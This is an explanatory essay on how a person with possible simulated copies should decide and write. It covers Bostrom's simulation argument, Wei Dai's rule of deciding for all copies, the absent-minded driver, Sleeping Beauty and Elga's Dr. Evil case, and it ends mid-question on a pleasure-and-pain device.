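# Acting and writing for all of one's copies, including simulated ones

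## Copies, simulations and readers

An ancestor simulation is a detailed computer simulation of people like those in the simulators' own past. Nobody on Earth can build one today, but if a later civilisation runs many of them, some may contain people who think exactly as certain people in an unsimulated world do. An author working on an essay may then have many counterparts, each typing the same essay at the same point in a simulated history. The author has to decide whom to write for, given that one of these authors is outside any simulation and the rest are inside.

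The question comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to decision theory on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In 2010, forum members were discussing videos in which its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, answered questions, including one about the probability that our world is "the ultimate base layer of reality". In the comments under *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a reader wondered why he should expect to be an original human of about the year 2000 if later minds were going to run ancestor simulations. Dai replied that such a person should decide for all the copies together instead of assigning a probability to being one of them. About fifteen years later, Dai returned to his comment and added that he now also writes for possible simulators.

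### The simulation argument

The worry of that reader goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of three propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilisation at our level of development reaches a "posthuman" stage, at which it has most of the technology that physical law allows.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisation runs a significant number of ancestor simulations.
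3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation, and so, almost certainly, do we.

The argument assumes that a computer would have conscious experiences if it reproduced the computations of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance down to single synapses. Bostrom grants that this assumption is somewhat controversial and does not defend it. He estimates that a human brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, and that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built on design principles that engineers already understand, could perform about 10^42 operations per second. It could simulate that whole history in one second with a millionth of its capacity. Simulating the surroundings would take little extra computation, because the simulators would need to fill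 in only what somebody is looking at. Even if the estimates were wrong by several orders of magnitude, a posthuman civilisation could still run a huge number of simulations.

The rest is a ratio. Let P be the fraction of civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, N the average number of ancestor simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs, and H the average number of people who live in a civilisation before that stage. Each civilisation then accounts on average for H unsimulated people and P × N × H simulated ones, so that

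simulated share = (P × N × H) / (P × N × H + H) = (P × N) / (P × N + 1).

Bostrom splits N into two factors: I, the fraction of posthuman civilisations with any interest in running such simulations, and n, the average number that the interested ones run. Suppose one civilisation in a thousand reaches the posthuman stage, one in a thousand of those is interested, and each interested one runs a billion simulations. P × I × n is then 1,000, and the simulated share is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. With the same n, P × I would have to be one in a billion for the share to be a half. Since n could be far larger than a billion, the share stays close to one unless P or I is close to zero, and those two cases are the first and second propositions.

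The formula has a flaw that went unnoticed for some years. It uses the same H for every civilisation, but Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, pointed out that civilisations that go on to run simulations might have much smaller populations beforehand than those that never do. Suppose a universe has two civilisations. One dies out after a trillion people have lived in it, and the other runs ten simulations of its own history after ten billion people have lived. The formula gives a simulated share of 83%, but there are 100 billion simulated people and 1,010 billion unsimulated ones, so the actual share is 9%. The simpler of their two repairs is to assume that the average populations do not differ by an astronomical factor, and they show that the three-way conclusion holds even if they differ by a factor of up to a million. That assumption seems safe enough.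 An infinite universe is a harder case, because the share of simulated people has no definite value. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, proposes calculating the share within a sphere and taking its limit as the sphere grows.

Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from the share of observers who are simulated to what any one person should believe. Under this principle, if a fraction x of all observers with human-type experiences live in simulations, and nothing in your own experience bears on whether you are among them, your degree of belief that you are should be x. He compares this to a DNA sequence that x% of the population carries and that has no noticeable effects. Without a test, anyone should put their chance of carrying it at x%, however much the carriers differ from one another in other ways.

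Weatherson (2003) objected in *Are You a Sim?* that a principle of this form has false instances. A person with specific information about whether he has some property should be guided by that information rather than by the proportion of people who have it. Bostrom's wording already limits the principle to people who lack such information, and Weatherson examined that narrower reading too. Much therefore depends on what counts as having no information. A related objection is that we might be early, with all the simulations still to come. Bostrom answers that simulated people cannot tell which generation they belong to either, so if everybody guesses "early", almost everybody guesses wrong.

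The argument may also seem to undermine itself, since a simulated person's evidence about computers may be evidence only about a simulated world. Bostrom replies that if we are in a simulation, the third proposition is true, and if we are not, the evidence is sound and the argument still holds.

None of this means that we live in a simulation. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's belief roughly evenly among the three propositions. In the FAQ he gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" and declines to name a figure. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, an article in *Analysis*, however, cites a 2005 paper of his for a figure of about 20%. An author who takes the argument seriously should therefore be unsure whether there are any simulated counterparts.

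### Copies, and not knowing which one you are

Bostrom's ratio counts everyone with broadly human experiences, but the author's question concerns only copies, a much narrower group. A copy here is any physical or simulated system whose decision-making mirrors yours, so that it decides whatever you decide. Copies agree without communicating, just as two calculators of the same model show the same answer to the same sum.

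Sharing someone's surroundings is neither necessary nor sufficient for being their copy. A copy could live in a simulation with crudely drawn stars and a hollow Earth, and would still be a copy if those differences didn't change what it decided. A neighbour with the same desk, books and view from the window is not a copy if he would write something different.

Even if 99.9% of people were simulated, a given author might have no copies, because all those simulated people might decide differently. In their second repair, Bostrom and Kulczycki narrow the count from all observers to those at our own place in history. They rank people by how close their births were to the creation of the first processor with a clock speed of at least 1 MHz. Each history contains at most one person with rank one billion. Even with a description this exact, the person who fits it in another history might be a dentist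 who never writes anything. Simulations might not contain exact copies of anyone, and this uncertainty affects how much simulated copies should count.

An author who has copies faces indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about who, where or when you are, as distinct from what the world is like. If you wake in the dark on a night train without a watch, you may know the timetable by heart and still not know which town is outside. Studying the timetable further won't help. Similarly, you could know that the world contains ancestor simulations and still not know whether you are in one. Bostrom applies his indifference principle only to this uncertainty about your own place, not to whether such simulations exist.

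The usual way to act under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and one chooses the option with the highest total. Suppose an author cares only about the number of readers. A journal that offers a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 readers, and otherwise none, has an expected value of 100, so the author should choose it over a newsletter with a guaranteed 50.

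Applying this to copies seems to require the probability of being a particular copy, which the self-sampling assumption can supply. Under this assumption, you should reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers in some class. If the class contains one unsimulated author and 99 simulated copies, the chance of being the unsimulated one is 1 in 100. The assumption does not specify which class to use, and a poor choice leads to strange conclusions. In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom works through thought experiments in which the class includes every intelligent observer who will ever have existed, and he treats the counterintuitive results as a reason to look for a more general theory.

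The simulation argument requires less than this. Bostrom contrasts it with the doomsday argument, in which we reason as if we were random members of the whole human race, past and future, even though we know which century we live in. His bland indifference principle applies only when we lack such knowledge. Exact copies are the easiest case for it, because they have the same information and experiences and so cannot tell themselves apart. Someone who follows Dai's rule does not use the resulting probability even in that case.

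### Who can read the page

It makes sense for an author to take their copies into account when deciding what to write, but not to expect the copies to read the result. Talk of "one's copies as an audience" confuses these two ideas. The copies are co-authors who each write the same text by the same reasoning, so by the time it is finished, each already knows what it contains.

The possible readers are other people, and they fall into three groups.

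An author normally thinks of readers in the unsimulated world, such as colleagues, strangers and perhaps later generations. These readers receive the text that the unsimulated author wrote, and they can act on it in that world.

Each copy may also have simulated people around it, such as the editor and the forum members, who read what that copy writes. Their number depends on how complete the simulation is. Bostrom considers "me-simulations", which contain a single conscious mind. Everybody else in them is a "shadow-person", whom the simulators model only well enough that the central figure notices nothing wrong. A copy in a me-simulation might publish to great acclaim and have no conscious reader in its own world. Bostrom does not think we should expect to be in a me-simulation without special reason, since they would have to outnumber full ancestor simulations by about 100 billion to one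 before most simulated persons lived in them.

The simulators are whoever runs a simulation and can observe what happens in it. In Bostrom's account, they could monitor everything, including the detailed beliefs in every simulated brain, so they could read an unpublished draft as easily as a printed book. But the simulation argument alone gives no reason to think that anyone is reading a particular page.

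The simulators and the readers in the unsimulated world may be the same people. If the simulators live in an unsimulated world and are replaying their own past, they are the successors of the original author's contemporaries, and their archives may hold the original essay. They are readers when they read the text that survived from the author's time, and simulators when they see a simulated copy write it. The simulators and the readers may equally be different people, because simulators can themselves live in a simulation that somebody else runs.

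Bostrom writes in the FAQ that, "to a first approximation", we should do the same things whether or not we are in a simulation, such as brushing our teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind. Whether we are in a simulation may matter more for writing than for brushing our teeth, because a page has most of its effect through its readers, and these three groups could differ greatly in what they already know and what they can do. The unsimulated author and the simulated copies can't write a different page for each group, because they decide alike, so whatever one of them writes for any of these readers, they all write.

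## Deciding for all copies at once

Under Dai's rule, a person considers himself to be all of his copies at once. This sounds odd, because the probability of being a particular copy seems to exist whether or not anyone uses it. Dai began to doubt that probability in 2009, when he noticed a problem with one of the axioms behind expected utility.

### The Axiom of Independence

Under the Axiom of Independence, a person prefers A to B if and only if they prefer "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", for any outcomes A, B and C and any probability p above zero. For example, someone who likes tea better than coffee should prefer a ticket that gives tea on heads and water on tails to one that gives coffee on heads and water on tails. The water makes no difference, because it comes only if the coin has already ruled out both tea and coffee.

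The axiom is plausible here because only one of the two possible worlds is actual, so what would have happened in the other doesn't affect how good this one is. It also lets people calculate expected utility by valuing the consequences of a choice in each possible world separately.

Dai pointed out that this justification no longer holds when p is the probability of being at one place rather than another within a single world. Both places are then actual. Events at one may physically affect the other, in which case the consequences of a choice "at this place" have no clear boundary. Or a person may care about the combination of what happens at the two places, and then he can't judge the consequences at one without knowing what happens at the other.

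His example is of the second kind. Someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. You want at least one of you to get an effective vaccine. Dai gives no probabilities, but suppose exactly one vaccine works and each is equally likely to be the one. If both of you press A, there is an even chance that neither is immune, and the same is true of B. If both of you press C, one of you is certain to be immune, so you should press C.

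You can't reach that answer by assigning a probability of one half to being the original and describing the consequences locally, as "I get vaccine A" and "I get vaccine B". These are equally good, since the vaccines are equally likely to work. Button C offers a half chance of each, and by the axiom a mixture of two equally good outcomes is as good as either, so on this calculation there is no reason to press C. The mistake is to give "I get vaccine A" a value of its own, because that value depends on what your counterpart gets, and you would prefer B if your counterpart had A.

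The alternative is to describe the consequences globally. Pressing A means that both of you get vaccine A, and pressing C means that the original gets A and the clone gets B. These descriptions are the same whichever of the two you are. If U is the value of one vaccine each and q is your probability of being the original, the expected utility of pressing C is

qU + (1 − q)U = U,

whatever q is. The probability that vaccine A works still matters, but that is ordinary uncertainty about the world. The probability of being the original has a job only in the local description, which gives the wrong answer.

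*Duplication versus probability*, by the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong, gives a simpler case. A messenger carrying a message to his general falls into a deep hole. He can pull a lever that would create a duplicate of him outside, or tear out the lever's wiring and use it as a rope, which gives him a 50% chance of climbing out. If the message is what matters, he should pull the lever, because the duplicate is then certain to deliver it. Having one messenger inside the hole and one outside is therefore quite different from having a 50% chance of being outside. A reader objected that nobody thought duplication was the same as probability, only that it resembled it. For instance, after many rounds of duplication, most of the duplicates would remember a history that looked like a run of fair coin tosses. Armstrong replied that if duplication were a probability, pulling the lever would violate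 the Axiom of Independence.

Both examples depend on what the person wants. Armstrong accepts that some selfish people would treat the two ways out of the hole alike, and someone who wanted only his own immunity would have no reason to prefer button C. Dai's conclusion was fairly cautious. He asked the forum whether he had missed something, and suggested that "the probability of being at a location" would have to get its meaning from some extended decision theory. Until then, he thought, it was not completely clear what people arguing over such probabilities in the simulation argument disagreed about.

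### When the decision settles how many copies there are

In the vaccine example there are two people whichever button they press, but with ancestor simulations the number of people may depend on what they decide. Dai gave a further reason for the rule in a reply to a reader of his 2010 comment. The unsimulated person's decision can interact with those of the simulated people. If the unsimulated person decides badly, the simulations might never exist, so Dai thinks it makes no sense to put a probability on being in one.

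Suppose an official in an unsimulated world must sign a treaty or refuse. If she signs, civilisation survives and its successors later replay her life in 99 simulations. If she refuses, civilisation collapses and nobody simulates anything. Her chance of being simulated is 99% if she is going to sign and zero if she is going to refuse. She can't base her decision on this chance, because she would need to have decided already to know it.

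Dai compared this to the problem of the absent-minded driver, from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* by the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that on the road he won't remember whether he has already passed one. He will reason the same way at both exits, so the driver at the first exit and the driver at the second are related in the same way as two copies.

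If he has to choose outright between leaving and continuing, he cannot get home, and the best he can do is always continue and sleep at the motel. He does better by using a random device. Let p be the probability with which he continues at any exit he comes to. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

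The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, so the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3. This plan is worth 4/3, compared with 5/4 for tossing a fair coin at each exit.

He sets off and comes to an exit, as he knew he would. Nothing has changed, but he now asks how likely it is that this is the first one. Under his plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times out of three, so the odds are 3 to 2 and he gives the first exit a probability of 0.6. If he is at the second exit, continuing with probability p is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities, he gets

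0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²,

and this is highest at p = 1/3. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, gives the values: continuing with probability 1/3 now looks worth 9/5, and keeping to the plan only 8/5. So the driver abandons the plan. But he goes through the same reasoning at every exit he reaches, so in effect he has been following p = 1/3 all along, and V(1/3) is only 1.

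Part of the trouble is that the probability of 0.6 is no longer correct once the driver changes his plan. Yudkowsky calculates in *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* that if the driver kept revising his belief and his plan until they agreed, he would continue with probability 4/9, for an average payoff of about 1.19.

He could instead let the probability of being at the first exit vary with the plan he is considering, which makes it 1/(1 + p). His expected payoff then becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.53, still not the best plan. A reader commenting on Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* identified the fault, which is that the formula counts a drive past both exits twice, although the driver receives its payoff only once. The numerator is twice V(p), so it is still highest at p = 2/3. The maximum shifts because the formula divides by 1 + p, the average number of exits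 at which the driver finds himself.

It is possible to keep the probability and still arrive at 2/3. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argued that the example involves no paradox or inconsistency. In their view a driver at one exit controls only what he does there. He should take his behaviour at the other exit as fixed, while recognising that whatever reasoning convinces him here will convince him there too. Say he continues at the other exit with probability q. The chance that this is the first exit is 1/(1 + q), and continuing here with probability p is worth

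[1/(1 + q)] × [4p(1 − q) + pq] + [q/(1 + q)] × [4 − 3p] = (4p + 4q − 6pq)/(1 + q).

If q is below 2/3, he does best to continue for certain, and if it is above 2/3, he does best to leave for certain. Neither choice matches the q he assumed. At q = 2/3 every value of p is equally good, including 2/3, so 2/3 is the only policy he can consistently follow. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) calls a policy "ratifiable" if it is best assuming that the person follows it. In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann and colleagues repeat that the driver's best decision when planning is also his best when he acts.

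This removes the contradiction but raises other problems. Dai observes in his post that several policies can pass the test when only one of them is the best plan. If the driver has no random device, no policy passes, even though always continuing is plainly better than always leaving. Schwarz raises a different problem. A driver who is certain that he continues with probability 2/3 is indifferent between all his options, and he knows that he will be just as indifferent at the other exit, so it is unclear what justifies his certainty.

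Piccione and Rubinstein, who invented the puzzle, raised the most serious objection for copies. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why a driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when he will face identical circumstances further on. The method of Aumann and colleagues has him consider acting differently at one exit while his behaviour at the other stays the same. Copies can't differ in this way, because they decide alike by definition. Piccione and Rubinstein did not conclude that the driver must stick to his plan, however. They thought that one could reasonably analyse the problem in several ways and that decision theory could not give a definite answer.

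### Updateless decision theory

Dai asks in his post why the driver shouldn't simply remember his plan, or work it out again at each exit, and then carry it out. Updateless decision theory, which Dai had proposed on the forum, turns this into a general method. A person using it chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to everything he might observe. He considers the possible histories of the world, with the probabilities they had at the starting point. In each history he finds every place where his decision procedure runs, and he assumes that it gives the same answer wherever it receives the same information. He then values each history as a whole and picks the policy with the highest expected value.

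The theory is "updateless" because an observation determines which part of the policy the person carries out but doesn't change the probabilities he used to choose it. Information is still useful. If the first exit had a blue sign and the second a green one, the driver could adopt the policy "continue at blue, leave at green" and get home every time. But merely being at an exit doesn't help him, since he reaches at least one under every policy.

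In Dai's solution, a short computer program represents the road. The program runs the driver's decision procedure at the first exit and, if the answer is to continue, runs it again at the second. Each run receives a random string of symbols, so the procedure can give different answers at the two exits without any information about which exit it is at. The procedure calculates the program's average payoff and finds that it is highest when the answer is "exit" for a third of the possible strings. This is the same as the original plan, and the calculation doesn't use a probability of being at the first exit.

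The Axiom of Independence also holds again. The person assigns values to whole histories, only one of which is actual, so what happens in one has no effect on how good another would be. The official with the treaty can compare a history in which she signs and has 99 simulated copies with a history in which she refuses and has none. She can do this without knowing which of the hundred officials she would be, but she has to decide how much the simulated signings matter compared with the unsimulated one. Dai noted that a person might reasonably care mainly about the unsimulated one.

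Many people will feel that something is missing from this theory. A participant in the discussion of the driver accepted that it gives the right decisions but found it unsatisfying as an account of belief, because it doesn't give a probability that the driver is at the first exit. Someone later made a similar point about Dai's 2010 comment, calling its answer technically correct but incomplete. These objections are a reason to want a further theory of belief, though it is hard to see how the missing probability would help the driver, and using it might make his decision worse.

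### Anthropic decision theory and the price of a coupon

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) developed a closely related method, which he describes as the version of updateless decision theory for problems about one's own place in the world. His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of the day with a drug, and wake her again on Tuesday. She cannot tell these awakenings apart, so her Monday and Tuesday selves are copies of each other.

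"Halfers" say she should give heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes, because she always knew that she would wake and has learned nothing about the coin. This follows from the self-sampling assumption. "Thirders" say 1/3, because waking on Monday after heads, on Monday after tails and on Tuesday after tails are three equally likely situations that feel the same. They rely on the self-indication assumption, under which you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all possible observers.

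Armstrong does not side with either halfers or thirders. He argues that repeating the experiment many times would not settle the dispute, because Beauty answers twice after tails. Counting every answer supports a 1/3 probability of heads, while counting each experiment once supports 1/2. He therefore starts from what both sides agree on: the coin is fair, the copies decide alike, and Beauty has particular preferences.

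Each time she wakes, the experimenters offer her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. To find the most she should pay for it, call the price x. If the coin landed heads, she buys one coupon and loses x. If it landed tails, she buys two, because she makes the same decision on Tuesday as on Monday, and she gains 1 − x on each.

If the copies add up each other's gains, the policy of buying is worth

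½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − (3/2)x,

so Beauty should buy at any price below 2/3. If they average their gains, the two purchases after tails count only as 1 − x, and the policy is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x,

so she should buy only below 1/2. These are the prices one might expect from a thirder and a halfer respectively. Yet both calculations use the same probability, the one half for the coin, and neither uses a probability that today is Monday. They differ only in how the copies value one another.

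Someone who begins with the probability of tails must also choose how many of the purchases to count as her own doing. A thirder who counts only the coupon in her hand will pay up to 2/3, as will a halfer who counts both coupons after tails. A thirder who counts both will pay up to 4/5, and at any price above 2/3 she loses money on average. This is much the same error as counting the driver's journey twice. Whether to count both purchases is disputed between causal decision theory, in which only an act's effects matter, and evidential decision theory, in which whatever the act is evidence for matters too. Armstrong notes that evidential halfers and causal thirders generally behave alike, so one can't tell from Beauty's behaviour which probability she holds.

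The gap between adding and averaging grows with the number of copies. Suppose tails led to 100 awakenings instead of two. Copies who average would still pay no more than 50p, but copies who add would pay up to 100/101 of a pound, or about 99p. An author who is unsure whether ancestor simulations exist is in a similar position. A world full of simulations can dominate his decisions even if he thinks it fairly unlikely, but only if he adds up effects across copies rather than averaging them within each world.

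Averaging has its own difficulty, because the result depends on whom one includes. If Beauty averages over herself, her copies and eight other people whose welfare doesn't depend on the coupon, the most she will pay for it rises from 1/2 to about 0.64, and this approaches 2/3 as the number of outsiders increases. Armstrong compares this to the reference-class problem of the self-sampling assumption, where the probabilities depend on which observers one counts. The choice is still arbitrary, but it is now a question about whom she cares for, which people may find easier to answer.

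Selfish copies are harder to handle because "selfish" can mean different things. Armstrong imagines two possible people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Only one of them exists after heads, and both exist after tails. If Beauty cares only about herself as a physically continuous person, a heads world containing only Snow White doesn't matter to her, and she should pay up to 2/3. If she identifies with whichever psychologically identical woman exists after heads, she should pay up to 1/2.

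These answers partly rest on the idea that Beauty can make a plan on Sunday and keep to it. An author and his simulated copies have no Sunday, because no earlier person became all of them and could have chosen for them. Armstrong considers a version of this case in which a machine creates one or two Beauties depending on the coin, and he argues that the missing history is irrelevant. His example is an ordinary Beauty who has also forgotten her life before Monday, and who is offered the chance to buy those memories back for just long enough to make her decision. Nothing in them would alter her choice, so she should refuse to pay, and she should decide as if there had never been a Sunday. This seems right for the coupon, where the past adds no information about the stakes. A causal decision theorist might still reply that a Beauty with no Sunday has no reason to keep to a plan that nobody made.

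Simulated copies may also be imperfect, and Armstrong extends the method to people who are not identical. He defines a "linking" as a restriction on the joint decisions two people could reach. A linking is "self-confirming" if it comes true whenever both believe it. For exact copies, "We will decide the same" is self-confirming, but "We will decide differently" is not, because two copies who both believe it still reason identically and so decide the same. A person who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do likewise, and then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds.

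In one of his examples, each Beauty has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour, which would make the coupon worth 5p more to her. The Beauties can still rely on deciding alike at any price below 2/3 or more than 5p above it. But people who want different things also need an agreed way to divide the gains from cooperation, and Armstrong does not specify one. He recommends the theory for the gains it makes possible, without claiming that it is the ideal decision theory.

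People can still make good decisions using a probability of being a particular copy. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves that in additive problems, where the payoffs from separate decisions add up, a thirder who follows causal decision theory always maximises her expected total, while a halfer who follows it sometimes doesn't. Writing is additive if each copy's text affects only the people around that copy and the author wants the largest sum of good effects. It stops being additive if what the unsimulated author writes helps determine whether anyone runs the simulations.

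The driver's problem is not additive, since what he gains by continuing at the first exit depends on what he does at the second, and halfers may do better there. In his draft, Schwarz combined halfer probabilities with evidential decision theory and recovered exactly 4p − 3p², the value that the driver had calculated in the bar. A later article, *Lost memories and useless coins* (Schwarz, 2015), shows that the four ways of pairing halfing or thirding with causal or evidential decision theory lead to different solutions of the driver's problem. Anyone deciding by such a probability must therefore find the pairing that suits the problem. In both the 2017 result and Schwarz's draft, the test of a pairing is whether it agrees with the policy that was best at the outset, and a person who follows Dai's rule can work out that policy directly.

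## Deciding as one person who may be simulated

The reader whom Dai answered under *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky* assumed he was one person in one place, and put a probability on that place being a simulation. Most people would probably do the same. If you don't know which of several people you are, a probability is the usual way to express that uncertainty. You can also use it to judge how strongly to expect pain or pleasure in the next few minutes, which you can't do with Dai's rule, and this matters most when you have something at stake yourself.

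### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2004) describes Dr. Evil, a villain in an impregnable battlestation on the moon who plans to destroy the Earth with a bomb. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's exactly, including reading this message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the force never sends false or misleading messages.

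Elga argues that Dr. Evil can't reasonably stay certain of being the real Dr. Evil, even if he had resolved before the message arrived to ignore anything of this kind. Dr. Evil might think that he should stay certain, because he doesn't care about duplicates and so wouldn't mind if a duplicate were just as certain and wrong. But both men remember growing up as a young evil mastermind, and each knows that one of them never did. Neither can tell from the memory which one he is, so Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should give each possibility a probability of exactly one half.

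Elga calls the general principle Indifference. If two people in the same possible world are in states that feel exactly alike, someone who might be either should give the two possibilities equal credence, or degree of belief. The principle compares only possibilities within one world, so it doesn't imply that you are as likely to be a brain in a vat as a person with a body when those possibilities belong to different worlds. It does apply if you are confident that your own world contains brains in vats whose experiences feel exactly like yours. Elga borrows an example from the philosopher Hartry Field, in which a maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that they all receive their experiences from a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If there are many such brains, he should be fairly confident that he is one of them.

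Unlike Bostrom's bland indifference principle, Elga's principle covers only copies whose experiences exactly match the original's. It wouldn't cover a copy who could see that the simulated stars above him were crudely drawn, even if he made all the same decisions as the original.

Being unsure who you are doesn't by itself require an even split, and Elga has a separate argument for that. Researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep. They also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Al wakes without knowing who he is or how the coin landed. According to Elga, his credence in heads should be 10%, and it should stay at 10% if he learns that he is Al. It should also be 10% if he learns only that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Let a be his credence that he is Al. This last claim then amounts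 to

0.1a / [0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)] = 0.1,

which is true only if a is 1/2.

To support the last claim, Elga changes the story so that only one of the two wakes. If the coin lands heads, the researchers put the duplicate into a coma, and if it lands tails, they put Al into one. Whoever wakes then knows exactly what the claim assumes. Someone was going to wake in this state however the coin landed, so waking is no evidence about the coin, and his credence in heads should stay at 10%. Even if Al went to bed dreading the coma, whoever wakes shouldn't conclude that Al escaped it.

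Critics have replied that this is circular. If Al were 90% confident of being Al, the same formula would give heads a probability of 50%, so insisting on 10% already assumes that he is as likely to be one man as the other. The idea that waking tells him nothing about the coin is plausible in its own right, but someone who thinks that Al's memories count for a little would not accept it. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects to indifference principles in general, because adopting one tends to involve confusing risk with uncertainty and to lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases. If you draw a ball from an urn that you know is half red, you know the size of the risk. If you know nothing about the urn, you don't know that it is half red, and Dr. Evil's position may be more like this second case.

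Bostrom gives two arguments for his principle. In the first, most people are simulated and know that most people are, and everyone has to bet on whether they are simulated. Almost everyone wins if they all follow the principle and loses if they all bet the other way. The second argument imagines a series of situations in which the simulated share of people rises from 98% to 99.9% to 99.9999%, and finally to everybody. In the last one you could deduce that you were simulated, so it would be strange if your confidence had not approached certainty along the way. Anyone who thinks there is a correct credence to have will find this second argument hard to reject.

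### What Dr. Evil should do

Suppose that destroying the Earth is worth 100 to Dr. Evil, that torture is worth −1,000, and that surrendering is worth 0 whichever man he is. If he splits his credence evenly, refusing is worth

½ × 100 + ½ × (−1,000) = −450,

so he should surrender. Elga reaches the same conclusion, on the ground that the evil plans are not worth the risk of torture.

If Dr. Evil follows Dai's rule, he considers what happens if both men refuse. The original launches his bomb, and the force tortures Dup. If he cares only about the original, this is worth 100, so he should refuse, whatever the probability that he is Dup. If he cares equally about both men, it is worth 100 − 1,000 = −900, so he should surrender. This is twice the value he got by splitting his credence, because it adds the two men's outcomes instead of averaging them.

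So deciding for both copies doesn't determine whether he surrenders. It lets him act on his old indifference to duplicates without pretending to know that he isn't one. But it is hard on Dup, who follows the same policy and is tortured for the sake of a bomb he doesn't have. Whoever is reading the message knows that he may be Dup. If he wants above all to avoid pain himself, "I care only about the original" no longer describes what he wants, and he needs a way to account for the chance that he will be the one in pain.

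### Simulators as spectators

After reading an early version of Bostrom's argument, the economist Robin Hanson applied this kind of reasoning to a person's whole life in *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001). In his view, you should base your decisions on a weighted average over the worlds you might be living in. If you might be in a simulation, and an action would have different consequences there that you care about, the probability that you are in one should affect what you do. By "should" he means only what would satisfy ordinary human wants, such as living longer, avoiding pain, having influence and having others think well of you.

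Suppose an author could add a scandalous chapter to her memoirs. She would lose 10 units of standing with her ordinary readers, but if she is in a simulation, the chapter would amuse the simulators and bring her 30 units of extra life. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that she is simulated, the chapter has an expected benefit of 6 and she should leave it out. At 50%, the expected benefit is 15 and she should include it.

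Hanson estimates what simulators might want by looking at why people make simulations and stories today. Some would want to learn about the past, but he suspects the vast majority of historical simulations would be for entertainment. He imagines a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, made so that one person from the future can attend. It might last a single night and contain only the people in the building and a few others visible from it. If the guest went for a walk, the simulators might erase everyone at the party and fill the streets with new people. A simulated partygoer would have no reason to save for retirement, and one who wanted to go on living would try to keep the guest from leaving or getting bored.

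Nobody knows that they are at such a party, but Hanson thinks one can still draw general advice if most of the possible simulations favour the same behaviour. He suggests living more for today, because your world may end soon, and caring less about distant people, because the simulators may be running them only crudely. He also recommends trying to take part in pivotal events, being entertaining, which in practice means being dramatic, and staying interesting to the famous people around you, since a simulator may be playing one of them. He thinks even martyrdom might be worthwhile if your story became so compelling that others wanted to simulate you too. And in case the simulators enjoy rewarding and punishing people, he advises living in a way they would find praiseworthy.

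The simulators in this essay are spectators who can end the simulation or remove someone from it. A simulated person who pleases them benefits directly, by living longer or perhaps being rewarded. Hanson briefly discusses using one's writing to change what the simulators do in their own world, and only for the case in which every simulation faithfully reproduces all of human history, so none ends early. His advice then matters only to people who want to influence "real" history or have "real" people think well of them, and they can do so only through whoever is observing the simulation.

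It seems right to give some weight to the probability of being simulated, but the resulting advice depends on guesses about what simulators want, and some of these guesses can support opposite advice. If simulators tend to stop a simulation once enough people in it are confident that they are simulated, an author who wants to live should discourage such confidence. But Hanson notes that if many people in the simulators' own past said they were probably simulated, too few people saying so now might be a problem. Bostrom also considers simulators who reward and punish. Since nobody could be sure of living in an unsimulated world, even people who did would have a reason to behave well. But he thinks we understand simulators' motives too poorly to revise our plans much.

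### The pleasure-and-pain device

Someone who revisited Dai's 2010 comment proposed a case in which only your own experience is at stake. At midnight tomorrow, you will learn from a device whether you are in a simulation. Every simulation contains such a device, and nothing important depends on what you do before then. You can connect a second device to the first, which will give you X units of pleasure if you turn out to be simulated and Y units if you don't, with negative units meaning pain. X and Y presumably have opposite signs. How do you decide whether to switch the second device on?

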